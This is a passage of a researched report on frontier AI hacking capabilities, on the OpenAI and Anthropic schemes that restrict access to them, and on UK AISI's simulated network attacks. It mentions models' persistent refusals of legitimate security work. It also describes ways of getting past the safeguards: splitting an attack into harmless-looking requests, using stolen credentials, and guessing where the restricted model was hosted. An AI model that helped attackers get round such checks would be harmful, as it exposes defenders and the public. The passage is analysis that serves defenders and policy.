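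| Standard | No application needed | General models with ordinary safeguards, for tasks such as code review and patching |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on some general models, but usually not on the newest ones |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses and other large organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Red with extra approval | Red organisations that OpenAI approves separately | GPT-6 Cyber |

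Before the identity check, an individual who wants Blue must have a paid plan, turn on extra account security and register a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present at login. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check.

Companies go through a separate review. OpenAI may ask what security work they do, how they would use the models and which of their accounts need access. Buying other OpenAI products does not guarantee approval. Approved users must turn Daybreak on before it reduces refusals. They may not resell access or pass it on to their customers.

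### The argument against choosing defenders centrally

OpenAI argued in its April announcement that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear criteria and automated identity checks to determine access, instead of case-by-case choices by its staff. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an OpenAI action plan from the same month, criticised limiting powerful models to a very small number of approved partners. The plan named no company, but the description fits Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview.

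The plan assumes that attackers will use whatever tools they can get, and that models well below the frontier already help them. Anthropic's later misuse reports support this, since the attackers it caught had used models that any customer could buy. The plan also expects other developers, including makers of open models, to match the leading American companies before long, which would leave defenders only a limited time to use their advantage. OpenAI concludes that many organisations should have the best models during that time, because a few chosen partners can't fix everyone's systems.

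*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) offers some outside support for this view. It argues that keeping a model closed may reduce misuse, but makes the benefit to defenders depend on one company's private decisions about who gets access. Wider release, however, can make attacks cheaper. The paper treats Trusted Access as one promising middle course, although it relies on OpenAI's own description of the programme.

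OpenAI's argument is strongest when a new model is only slightly better than the alternatives available to attackers, because an attacker who gets past the checks then gains little. This made it a reasonable case for the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview, which OpenAI did not expect to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5. The argument is weaker for a model that is much better at building exploits. OpenAI has tightened access as its models have improved. It released GPT-5.6 Sol first as a limited preview, and its rules for GPT-6 Astra are stricter than those for earlier general models.

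OpenAI also still makes many of the central decisions it objected to. It writes the criteria, selects the regions and reviews the applications. One criterion is whether an applicant can strengthen the wider security community, which requires judgement and is hard to automate. Trusted Access is more open than a fixed list of partners because people can apply without an invitation, but OpenAI decides who gets access.

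### Can attackers get past the identity checks?

OpenAI acknowledged in February that some attackers might get through its identity checks. Its system card lists mistakes by the company that verifies identities and banned users who return under new names. Even a correct check can admit an attacker, because confirming someone's identity reveals little about their intentions. A person with real security experience and no record of abuse could pass and then misuse the access.

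Attackers might also take over the account of someone who has already passed verification, much as several of the attackers Anthropic caught had used stolen credentials to reach its models. The physical keys OpenAI requires make an individual's account much harder to steal with a password alone. For GPT-6 Cyber, organisations that connect through their own software must also use network addresses they have registered with OpenAI. These measures protect the login, but malicious software on a defender's computer might still use a session the defender has opened.

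Attackers may not need trusted access, because they could break a large operation into small requests that each look harmless, as the GTG-1002 group did with Claude. OpenAI called this risk "under-studied". At launch, OpenAI also required identity checks only for people who often made high-risk requests, so someone could use GPT-5.3-Codex for some time before having to verify their identity.

The checks still make it harder for banned users to return, and they give investigators a name to pursue if an attack comes to light. They probably deter ordinary criminals more than state-backed groups, which can obtain false documents or recruit people with genuine ones. Monitoring what verified users do is therefore at least as important as checking who they are.

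### Defenders who are left out or refused

Many small organisations can't benefit from trusted access even if they qualify. OpenAI acknowledged in its action plan that smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities often lack the staff to run such models, and proposed reaching them through security companies, industry bodies and government-supported programmes. It now has a partner scheme in which a security company's trained staff operate the models and the customer receives the results. Customers don't need in-house experts, but they have to find a partner and pay for the service unless someone subsidises it.

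In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support. State and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and the maintainers of open-source software can register for help. Later that month, OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to defend civilian infrastructure. The $1 billion is promised support, much of it in OpenAI's own products, so it is not yet evidence that small defenders are safer.

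There is more evidence for open-source software. In a project that OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, experts check the models' findings before they reach maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page reports 1,885 findings across 65 software projects and 661 fixes by the team, of which maintainers had accepted 458. The accepted fixes benefit everyone who installs them. The figures also show how much work remains after a model finds a possible flaw, which is a particular problem for volunteer maintainers.

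Refusals have also affected defenders who passed the checks. In August, OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced security work, such as building chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had complained of its persistent refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. These requests were unusually sensitive, so Blue may still be useful for everyday defence. But the results matter for independent researchers, because individuals can no longer apply for Red, which was open to them when it launched.

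On 19 August, users who had already passed verification reported in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that their Daybreak Blue access had disappeared. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected a limited number of users, and asked them to verify again. Several failed the new check, and some could not start it. One user reported that support staff had confirmed the fault but could not restore the earlier approval.

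OpenAI had presented automated checks as fairer than decisions by its staff, but when the check was wrong, the staff who handled the complaints couldn't correct it. OpenAI later apologised for the error but still required the affected users to reapply under its current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. A thread of complaints can't show how common such failures are.

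## Anthropic's decision not to release Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release it publicly. It gave a limited group of organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic chose these organisations itself, whereas OpenAI had released its first High-rated model to everyone.

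### A head start for defenders

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's skill to general progress in programming, reasoning and working without help. That progress made it better at both fixing flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to developers who would be less careful with them.

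Carlini and colleagues compared the arrival of language models that can find software flaws with that of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as some people had feared, but fuzzing is now a routine part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to favour defenders in the long run too, because developers can use them to remove bugs before publishing code. In the short run, they thought attackers might gain more if AI companies released such models carelessly. A head start would let the makers of the most widely used software repair some of that software before attackers had a comparable tool.

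The plan could work only if Mythos Preview was much better than the models attackers already had, and if defenders fixed a useful share of the flaws before someone else released a similar model.

Anthropic wanted to release models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to the public once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first.

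### What Glasswing members received

Anthropic's 11 initial outside partners were the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations also got access to the model. They could use it to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs, secure laptops and other devices, and run penetration tests on their systems.

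Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such large projects.

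The first group included few organisations that run physical infrastructure. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. But it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, so even the larger programme reached only a tiny fraction of them. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing members into one of the three tiers of its wider scheme for verified security professionals.

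### Anthropic's exploit tests

Anthropic's most direct comparison of Mythos Preview with its public model Claude Opus 4.6 used flaws in the Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had earlier found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Carlini and colleagues had each model try to build exploits for the flaws Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

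Those 181 exploits could not have taken over an ordinary user's computer. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a malicious page away from the rest of the machine. The count includes multiple exploits of the same flaws, because the models tried them repeatedly. The comparison between the models is still informative, since both were given the same task and the older one almost always failed.

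The second test required the models to find flaws as well as exploit them. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that tests such software with fuzzers. The researchers graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale, from a basic crash (level 1) to a full control-flow hijack (level 5), in which the attacker decides what the program does next. Opus 4.6's highest grade was level 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

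Ten successes in 7,000 runs is about one in 700. That rate would disappoint a company that relied on the model to check one program, but an attacker who can afford thousands of runs needs only a few to work.

Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known vulnerabilities in Linux, the operating system on most servers. The model selected 40 that looked exploitable and built working exploits in more than half of its attempts. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. In a few cases the model drew on attack guides that other people had published, so its results on previously unknown flaws are better evidence of its own ability. For example, it found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of a server, with no human help after the initial instructions.

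Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but even after several thousand scans it could not turn any of them into a working exploit, because Linux has several layers of protection. Its successful Linux exploits required the attacker to already have an ordinary account on the machine.

The claim most directly relevant to uplift was an anecdote. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a flaw that would let them run commands on another machine. They left it working overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Carlini and colleagues did not say how many engineers tried this or how many failed. Professional programmers at an AI company are also unlike most novices, and nobody measured what the same engineers could do without the model. The anecdote is consistent with the FreeBSD result, in which the person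 contributed almost nothing.

Two outside benchmarks later gave firmer evidence. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, with two hours for each, against 15 for Opus 4.6. ExploitGym leaves out the usual protections, but ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd developed, kept an important one on. It used 41 patched flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. The engine walls off the memory that holds a web page's data, so a flaw there should not give an attacker access to anything else. Mythos Preview got past this barrier and gained full control of the engine with 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model did so with any of them when using the same surrounding software. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench, but the benchmark's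 developers checked the results. Like the Firefox test, ExploitBench did not require a model to escape the browser's outer sandbox, so full control of the engine does not mean control of the whole computer.

### How serious were the flaws?

Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. At the time, more than 99% of its findings had no fix, so Anthropic could not describe them safely. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports instead. Once it releases those reports, anyone can check them against the fingerprints to confirm that Anthropic had them in April. The fingerprints can't show whether the flaws are real or serious.

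To support its severity ratings, Anthropic hired outside experts to review 198 reports. The experts gave the same rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%.

The model did less well in larger samples. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that it rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real vulnerabilities, but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. A later audit compared Claude's ratings with those of the people who maintain the software. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that where both had rated a finding, Claude had called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities.

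The 89% figure was therefore a poor guide to how well the model's severity ratings would hold up across all the findings. When Anthropic applied the lower confirmation rate to everything the model had rated high or critical, it still expected nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software alone, which was consistent with its claim of thousands.

### The price of the OpenBSD search

One of Anthropic's best-known examples was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine over the internet. The run that found it cost under $50, according to Carlini and colleagues, but it was one of about a thousand runs in a search that cost under $20,000 in total.

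The $50 figure is like the price of a winning lottery ticket. Nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed, so anyone who wanted the flaw had to be ready to pay for the others. If the chance of success on each run was one in a thousand, the expected cost was:

average cost per run ÷ chance of success = $20 ÷ 0.001 = $20,000

This is a rough estimate, because the true odds are hard to judge from one success. A second team might find the same flaw after 200 runs or after 3,000.

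The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in all, they cost about $500 each on average, which is a useful figure for a defender who wants to fix everything. An attacker who wanted to take over OpenBSD machines would have spent the full $20,000 without finding a way in, because the crash was the most serious flaw the search found. Neither figure includes the cost of checking and reporting the findings.

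Many criminals can afford even the larger sum. The extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 usually demanded at least $75,000 from each victim.

### AISLE's tests of small models

AISLE, a security company that competes with Anthropic in finding flaws, soon questioned whether any of this required a restricted model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed eight small or cheap models the piece of code that contained the FreeBSD flaw, and all eight found it. The smallest used 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

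The OpenBSD flaw was harder. GPT-OSS-120b, a small model that anyone can download, worked out the whole problem, but another open model classified the code as secure. Fort concluded that no single model was best at security work and that the expertise and software built around a model mattered more than the model itself.

Fort did an important part of the search himself by choosing which code to show the models. A real search starts with an entire program, which may contain hundreds of thousands of files. Fort acknowledged this and that some prompts contained hints, so the results are an upper limit on what the small models would find by themselves.

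After a reader found that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort ran six of the models on that code three times each. Three models wrongly called it vulnerable every time, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A model that gives the same answer before and after the repair has not shown that it can recognise the flaw. Used on a large program, it would produce a flood of false alarms for the maintainers.

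AISLE's record on real software is better support for its argument. Fort wrote that AISLE's system, which uses a mixture of models, had found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects since mid-2025. In at least one case, according to VulnCheck, AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. So skilled teams could already find serious flaws without Mythos Preview.

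Exploits were Anthropic's main reason for the restriction. Fort asked the small models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible plans. None had the tools to build or test an exploit. The Decoder noted that AISLE and a second team that repeated some of Anthropic's examples both accepted that Mythos Preview might still be better at producing usable exploits.

### A single low-severity flaw in curl

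A scan of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, tested the sceptics' doubts on real code. The project's founder and lead developer accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it. Someone who already had access to the model scanned the code instead and sent the results on 6 May.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 other bugs, nearly all of them real. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, a curl developer, saw no sign that Mythos Preview was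 much better than those tools, and called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing".

Curl probably still had many flaws when Mythos Preview scanned it, so the many earlier checks are unlikely to explain why the scan found so few. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by late May the project had confirmed 12 vulnerabilities for its next release, a record. By November the total for the year was 81. Some of these flaws may have been introduced after the scan, but most probably existed before it. Outside researchers, many of them using AI, had found flaws that Mythos Preview missed, though they had many more attempts over several months and Mythos Preview's results came from a single scan.

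Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects produced a similar result in November, when it sent curl a larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Anthropic does not appear to disclose which model the service uses, so this is stronger evidence that Claude models overrate flaws than that Mythos Preview does.

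### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on 11 June 2026, two days after Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a cyber index and fitted a trend line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, so on the earlier trend a model this good would have arrived around November. The 90% interval ran from three to 13 months, but even the low end is a noticeable jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

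The review also explained why some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some early tests had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that performed similarly to GPT-5.5. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The stronger version that Glasswing members received outperformed GPT-5.5 on newer and harder tests and in UK AISI's simulated networks.

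Epoch AI had no comparable benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations had recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Glasswing, but also with a great deal of new spending, as Anthropic was handing out up to $100 million in credits and OpenAI was paying for similar work. If those organisations had spent as much on an older model, they might have found many of the same flaws.

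Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers. It fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 for Firefox 148. This comparison is also not a fair test of the two models, because they searched different versions of Firefox and Mozilla did not report spending the same time and money on each search.

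Epoch AI suspected that the practical gain in finding flaws came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. A model that builds exploits can use them to check its own findings, which saves people time. Maintainers' later ratings support only part of this, because most of Claude's findings were real but it often overstated their severity.

The evidence, including several tests from outside the company, favours Anthropic on exploits, but the sceptics have the better case on discovery. The difference matters for the restriction because attackers need both to find flaws and to exploit them. If public models could already find many flaws, a model that reliably turned them into exploits would remove the harder of the two remaining obstacles.

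### Was it marketing?

Anthropic had commercial reasons to make the model sound dangerous. Its announcement drew worldwide attention, and the partners receiving free credits could become paying customers. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called the company's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival and was then promoting wider access for defenders. The same charge carried more weight from Stenberg, who had no competing product.

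The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without releasing the details. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but the secrecy kept outsiders from checking its largest claims for months.

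A shortage of computing capacity could also have encouraged a limited release. Large models are expensive to run, and serving a few dozen organisations takes far less hardware than serving millions of customers. Anthropic gave safety as its reason, and the small size of the programme is consistent with either explanation. The company could have had several motives, but they would not affect Mythos Preview's results on ExploitBench. Restricting access also meant that Anthropic lost sales to other customers.

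### Unauthorised users on the first day

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had bypassed the access limits on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group reportedly combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was.

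The users showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg, but said they had not used the model for hacking. Anthropic investigated and saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Nobody reported a theft of the model's weights. Without the weights, the group depended on a copy that Anthropic or its contractor could shut off.

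David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people inside the roughly 40 listed companies probably had access. He also assumed that China already had the model, but offered no evidence.

The incident exposed a difficulty with the approach, because each new member helps to protect more software but also brings more employees and contractors whose accounts an outsider could use. Anthropic required the organisations that joined in June to meet its security standards first. The original leak came through a contractor rather than a Glasswing partner, so checks on members would not have prevented it.

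### How many flaws defenders fixed

Glasswing quickly found more flaws than people could deal with. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found over 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate lower than human testers'. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. Anthropic did not publish a total for the fixes its partners made in their own products, so most of the programme's benefit is hard to measure.

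Anthropic's figures for open-source software are more complete. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals on a page that Anthropic had just launched to track its reports. The later figures come from the same page, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November. They cover all Claude models, not only Mythos Preview.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
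|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported vulnerabilities with a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a fix | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, but the number without one also rose, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some maintainers probably fixed flaws without announcing it, so the number still unfixed may be lower. Users still have to install the fixes.

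Every step was limited by how fast people could work. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real by November, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports from that process. It sent another 3,225 reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. At curl, Stenberg was spending almost every day on security reports from all sources and worried about the team's health.

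The records were also unreliable. About five months into the project, Garrity found that Anthropic's summary gave a total of 421 fixes, but its detailed list showed only 202. In 18 cases, someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) later acknowledged that many of the company's reported findings duplicated one another. Anthropic removed the duplicates in November, which lowered three of its totals.

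Companies that used AI on their own code fixed vulnerabilities much faster, as they did not have to write to a volunteer and wait for an answer. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells, fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7. That model was publicly available, which suggests that many organisations could have begun this work without access to Mythos Preview.

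In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without adequate safeguards. In November, a month before the earliest date in that forecast, seven in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software still had no known fix.

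## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview mostly measured single skills, such as turning a known flaw into a working exploit. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests whether a model can combine those skills into a complete attack on a company's network, and it has repeated such tests as new models arrived. Critics accused Anthropic of marketing, but that charge does not apply to the institute because it has no model to sell.

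### From hacking puzzles to whole networks

UK AISI began tracking the hacking skills of AI models in 2023. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about this work, explains that the institute often had only a short time with a model before its release, so it chose automated tests, starting with capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs).

By 2026, UK AISI had 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks test skills such as attacking websites, breaking encryption and working out how a compiled program functions. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

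UK AISI uses cyber ranges to simulate attacks that take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI explains that the chain of planted vulnerabilities begins when the attacker already has access to the network, so these ranges leave out the first stage of a real intrusion.

UK AISI has used a range called The Last Ones most often in its published comparisons. It has four subnets, or separate sections of the network, and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. To steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, the model must map the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords and move from one machine to the next. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

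According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model can use Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common hacking tools, and some additional security software. A simple agent program runs the model's commands. When the record of the model's work grows too long, the program condenses the earlier parts so that the model can continue.

UK AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, which it groups into nine milestones. It can then report how far a model gets on average as well as how often it finishes. If it counted only completed attacks, a model that failed at step 31 would look no better than one that failed at step 2.

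### How the token budget affects the score

UK AISI limited each attempt at The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, which capped how much the model could read and write while working on the attack. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. An attempt may therefore have failed only because the model ran out of tokens.

UK AISI gave some older models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, no more than 10 million tokens on this range, so their final scores are not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's. However, UK AISI also published each model's progress at smaller token budgets.

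Attackers can use as many tokens as they can pay for. At the price Anthropic set for Project Glasswing members, 100 million tokens would cost at least $2,500 before any discounts. That would be expensive for a hobbyist but not for a criminal who expects a ransom.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

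Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in total, 96 of them in the three attempts in which it finished the attack. Its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. This comparison favors Opus 4.6 somewhat, because it leaves out Mythos Preview's best attempts and none of Opus 4.6's. Still, most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three complete attacks.

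Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates the network of a site with industrial control systems (computers that run physical machinery). It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure gave little information about whether it could have attacked the industrial systems.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon produced similar results. Digital Watch reported average scores on expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. UK AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview. The difference between the two Mythos Preview scores is larger than GPT-5.5's lead, so the lead is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 was better. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts (later coverage said 3 of 10) but did not complete Cooling Tower.

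These results appeared to weaken the case for restricting Mythos Preview, since OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public. But UK AISI then tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, saved later in the model's development. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This is consistent with Epoch AI's later finding that some early comparisons had used an unfinished version of the model.

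Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, so a rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is somewhat better evidence of progress, because no model UK AISI had previously tested had completed that range.

### What a 30% success rate means for an attacker

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts may sound unreliable, but an attacker can try again. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success and no attempt affects another. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is then:

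1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵ = 1 − 0.168 ≈ 0.83

At a 30% success rate, the attacker would have about an 83% chance of getting in at least once in five attempts. That rate is a rough estimate, based on three successes in 10 attempts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, which puts the chance of getting in at least once in five attempts anywhere from 29% to more than 99%.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. That is reasonable in a range, where nobody responds to a failed attack. A real security team might notice the first attempt, reset the stolen passwords, block the attacker's connection and repair the flaw. If these measures cut the chance of success to 10% for each of the four later attempts, the total would fall from 83% to about 54%. If they shut the attacker out, the total would be 30%.

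Attempts can also fail for the same reason. If a network has no flaw the model can exploit, the fifth attempt has no better chance than the first. But attackers may learn something useful from each failure.

The 83% figure better fits a criminal who attacks five similar companies once each and doesn't mind which of them pays, because no single security team gets a chance to learn from the earlier attempts. Even then, the companies may use the same security product, whose maker can warn all of them after the first attack.

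### How fast the models are improving

UK AISI also estimates models' time horizons, meaning the length of hacking tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. For example, a model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at about 80% of tasks that take an expert an hour.

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The change is larger than it may seem. An eight-month doubling time means growth of about 2.8 times a year, while 4.7 months means about 5.9 times:

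2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8 and 2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9

Newer models then exceeded the earlier projections. By December, UK AISI had raised its forecasts several times that year and saw no evidence that the acceleration was slowing.

The February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget for The Last Ones, so it probably understates what a well-funded attacker could get from the models. The estimates also depend on which tasks UK AISI chose and on its judgement of how long experts take. They are better evidence that progress is fast than that it will continue at a particular rate.

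### Zero Energy

After April, UK AISI built a series of harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published the first results from the hardest, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a route for the model to find.

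Experts reviewed the security of the design, and UK AISI used threat modelling, which means listing the ways an attacker is likely to get in and planning defences against them. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. The work took five months. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" than it did.

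UK AISI tested three OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. The earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
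| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The small number of runs matters less here than in April, because 12 successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least about 74% under the same conditions, at the same 95% confidence level.

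GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to compromise the network, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Both cost about $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer model was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports compared those five hours with the five months that people had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that those months were spent building the range, so the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

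GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that a high score on a range with a planted route does not guarantee success on a network without one. The model had outperformed every other model in an earlier comparison on The Last Ones, including Anthropic's Mythos 5. UK AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The institute could not say exactly how much harder Zero Energy was than its earlier ranges.

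The two Astra models succeeded partly by doing what UK AISI called "original and experimental security research". They formed theories about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen a model do this in its ranges before. Such research is more worrying than skilled use of known methods, because defenders can prepare for known methods.

### The setup error

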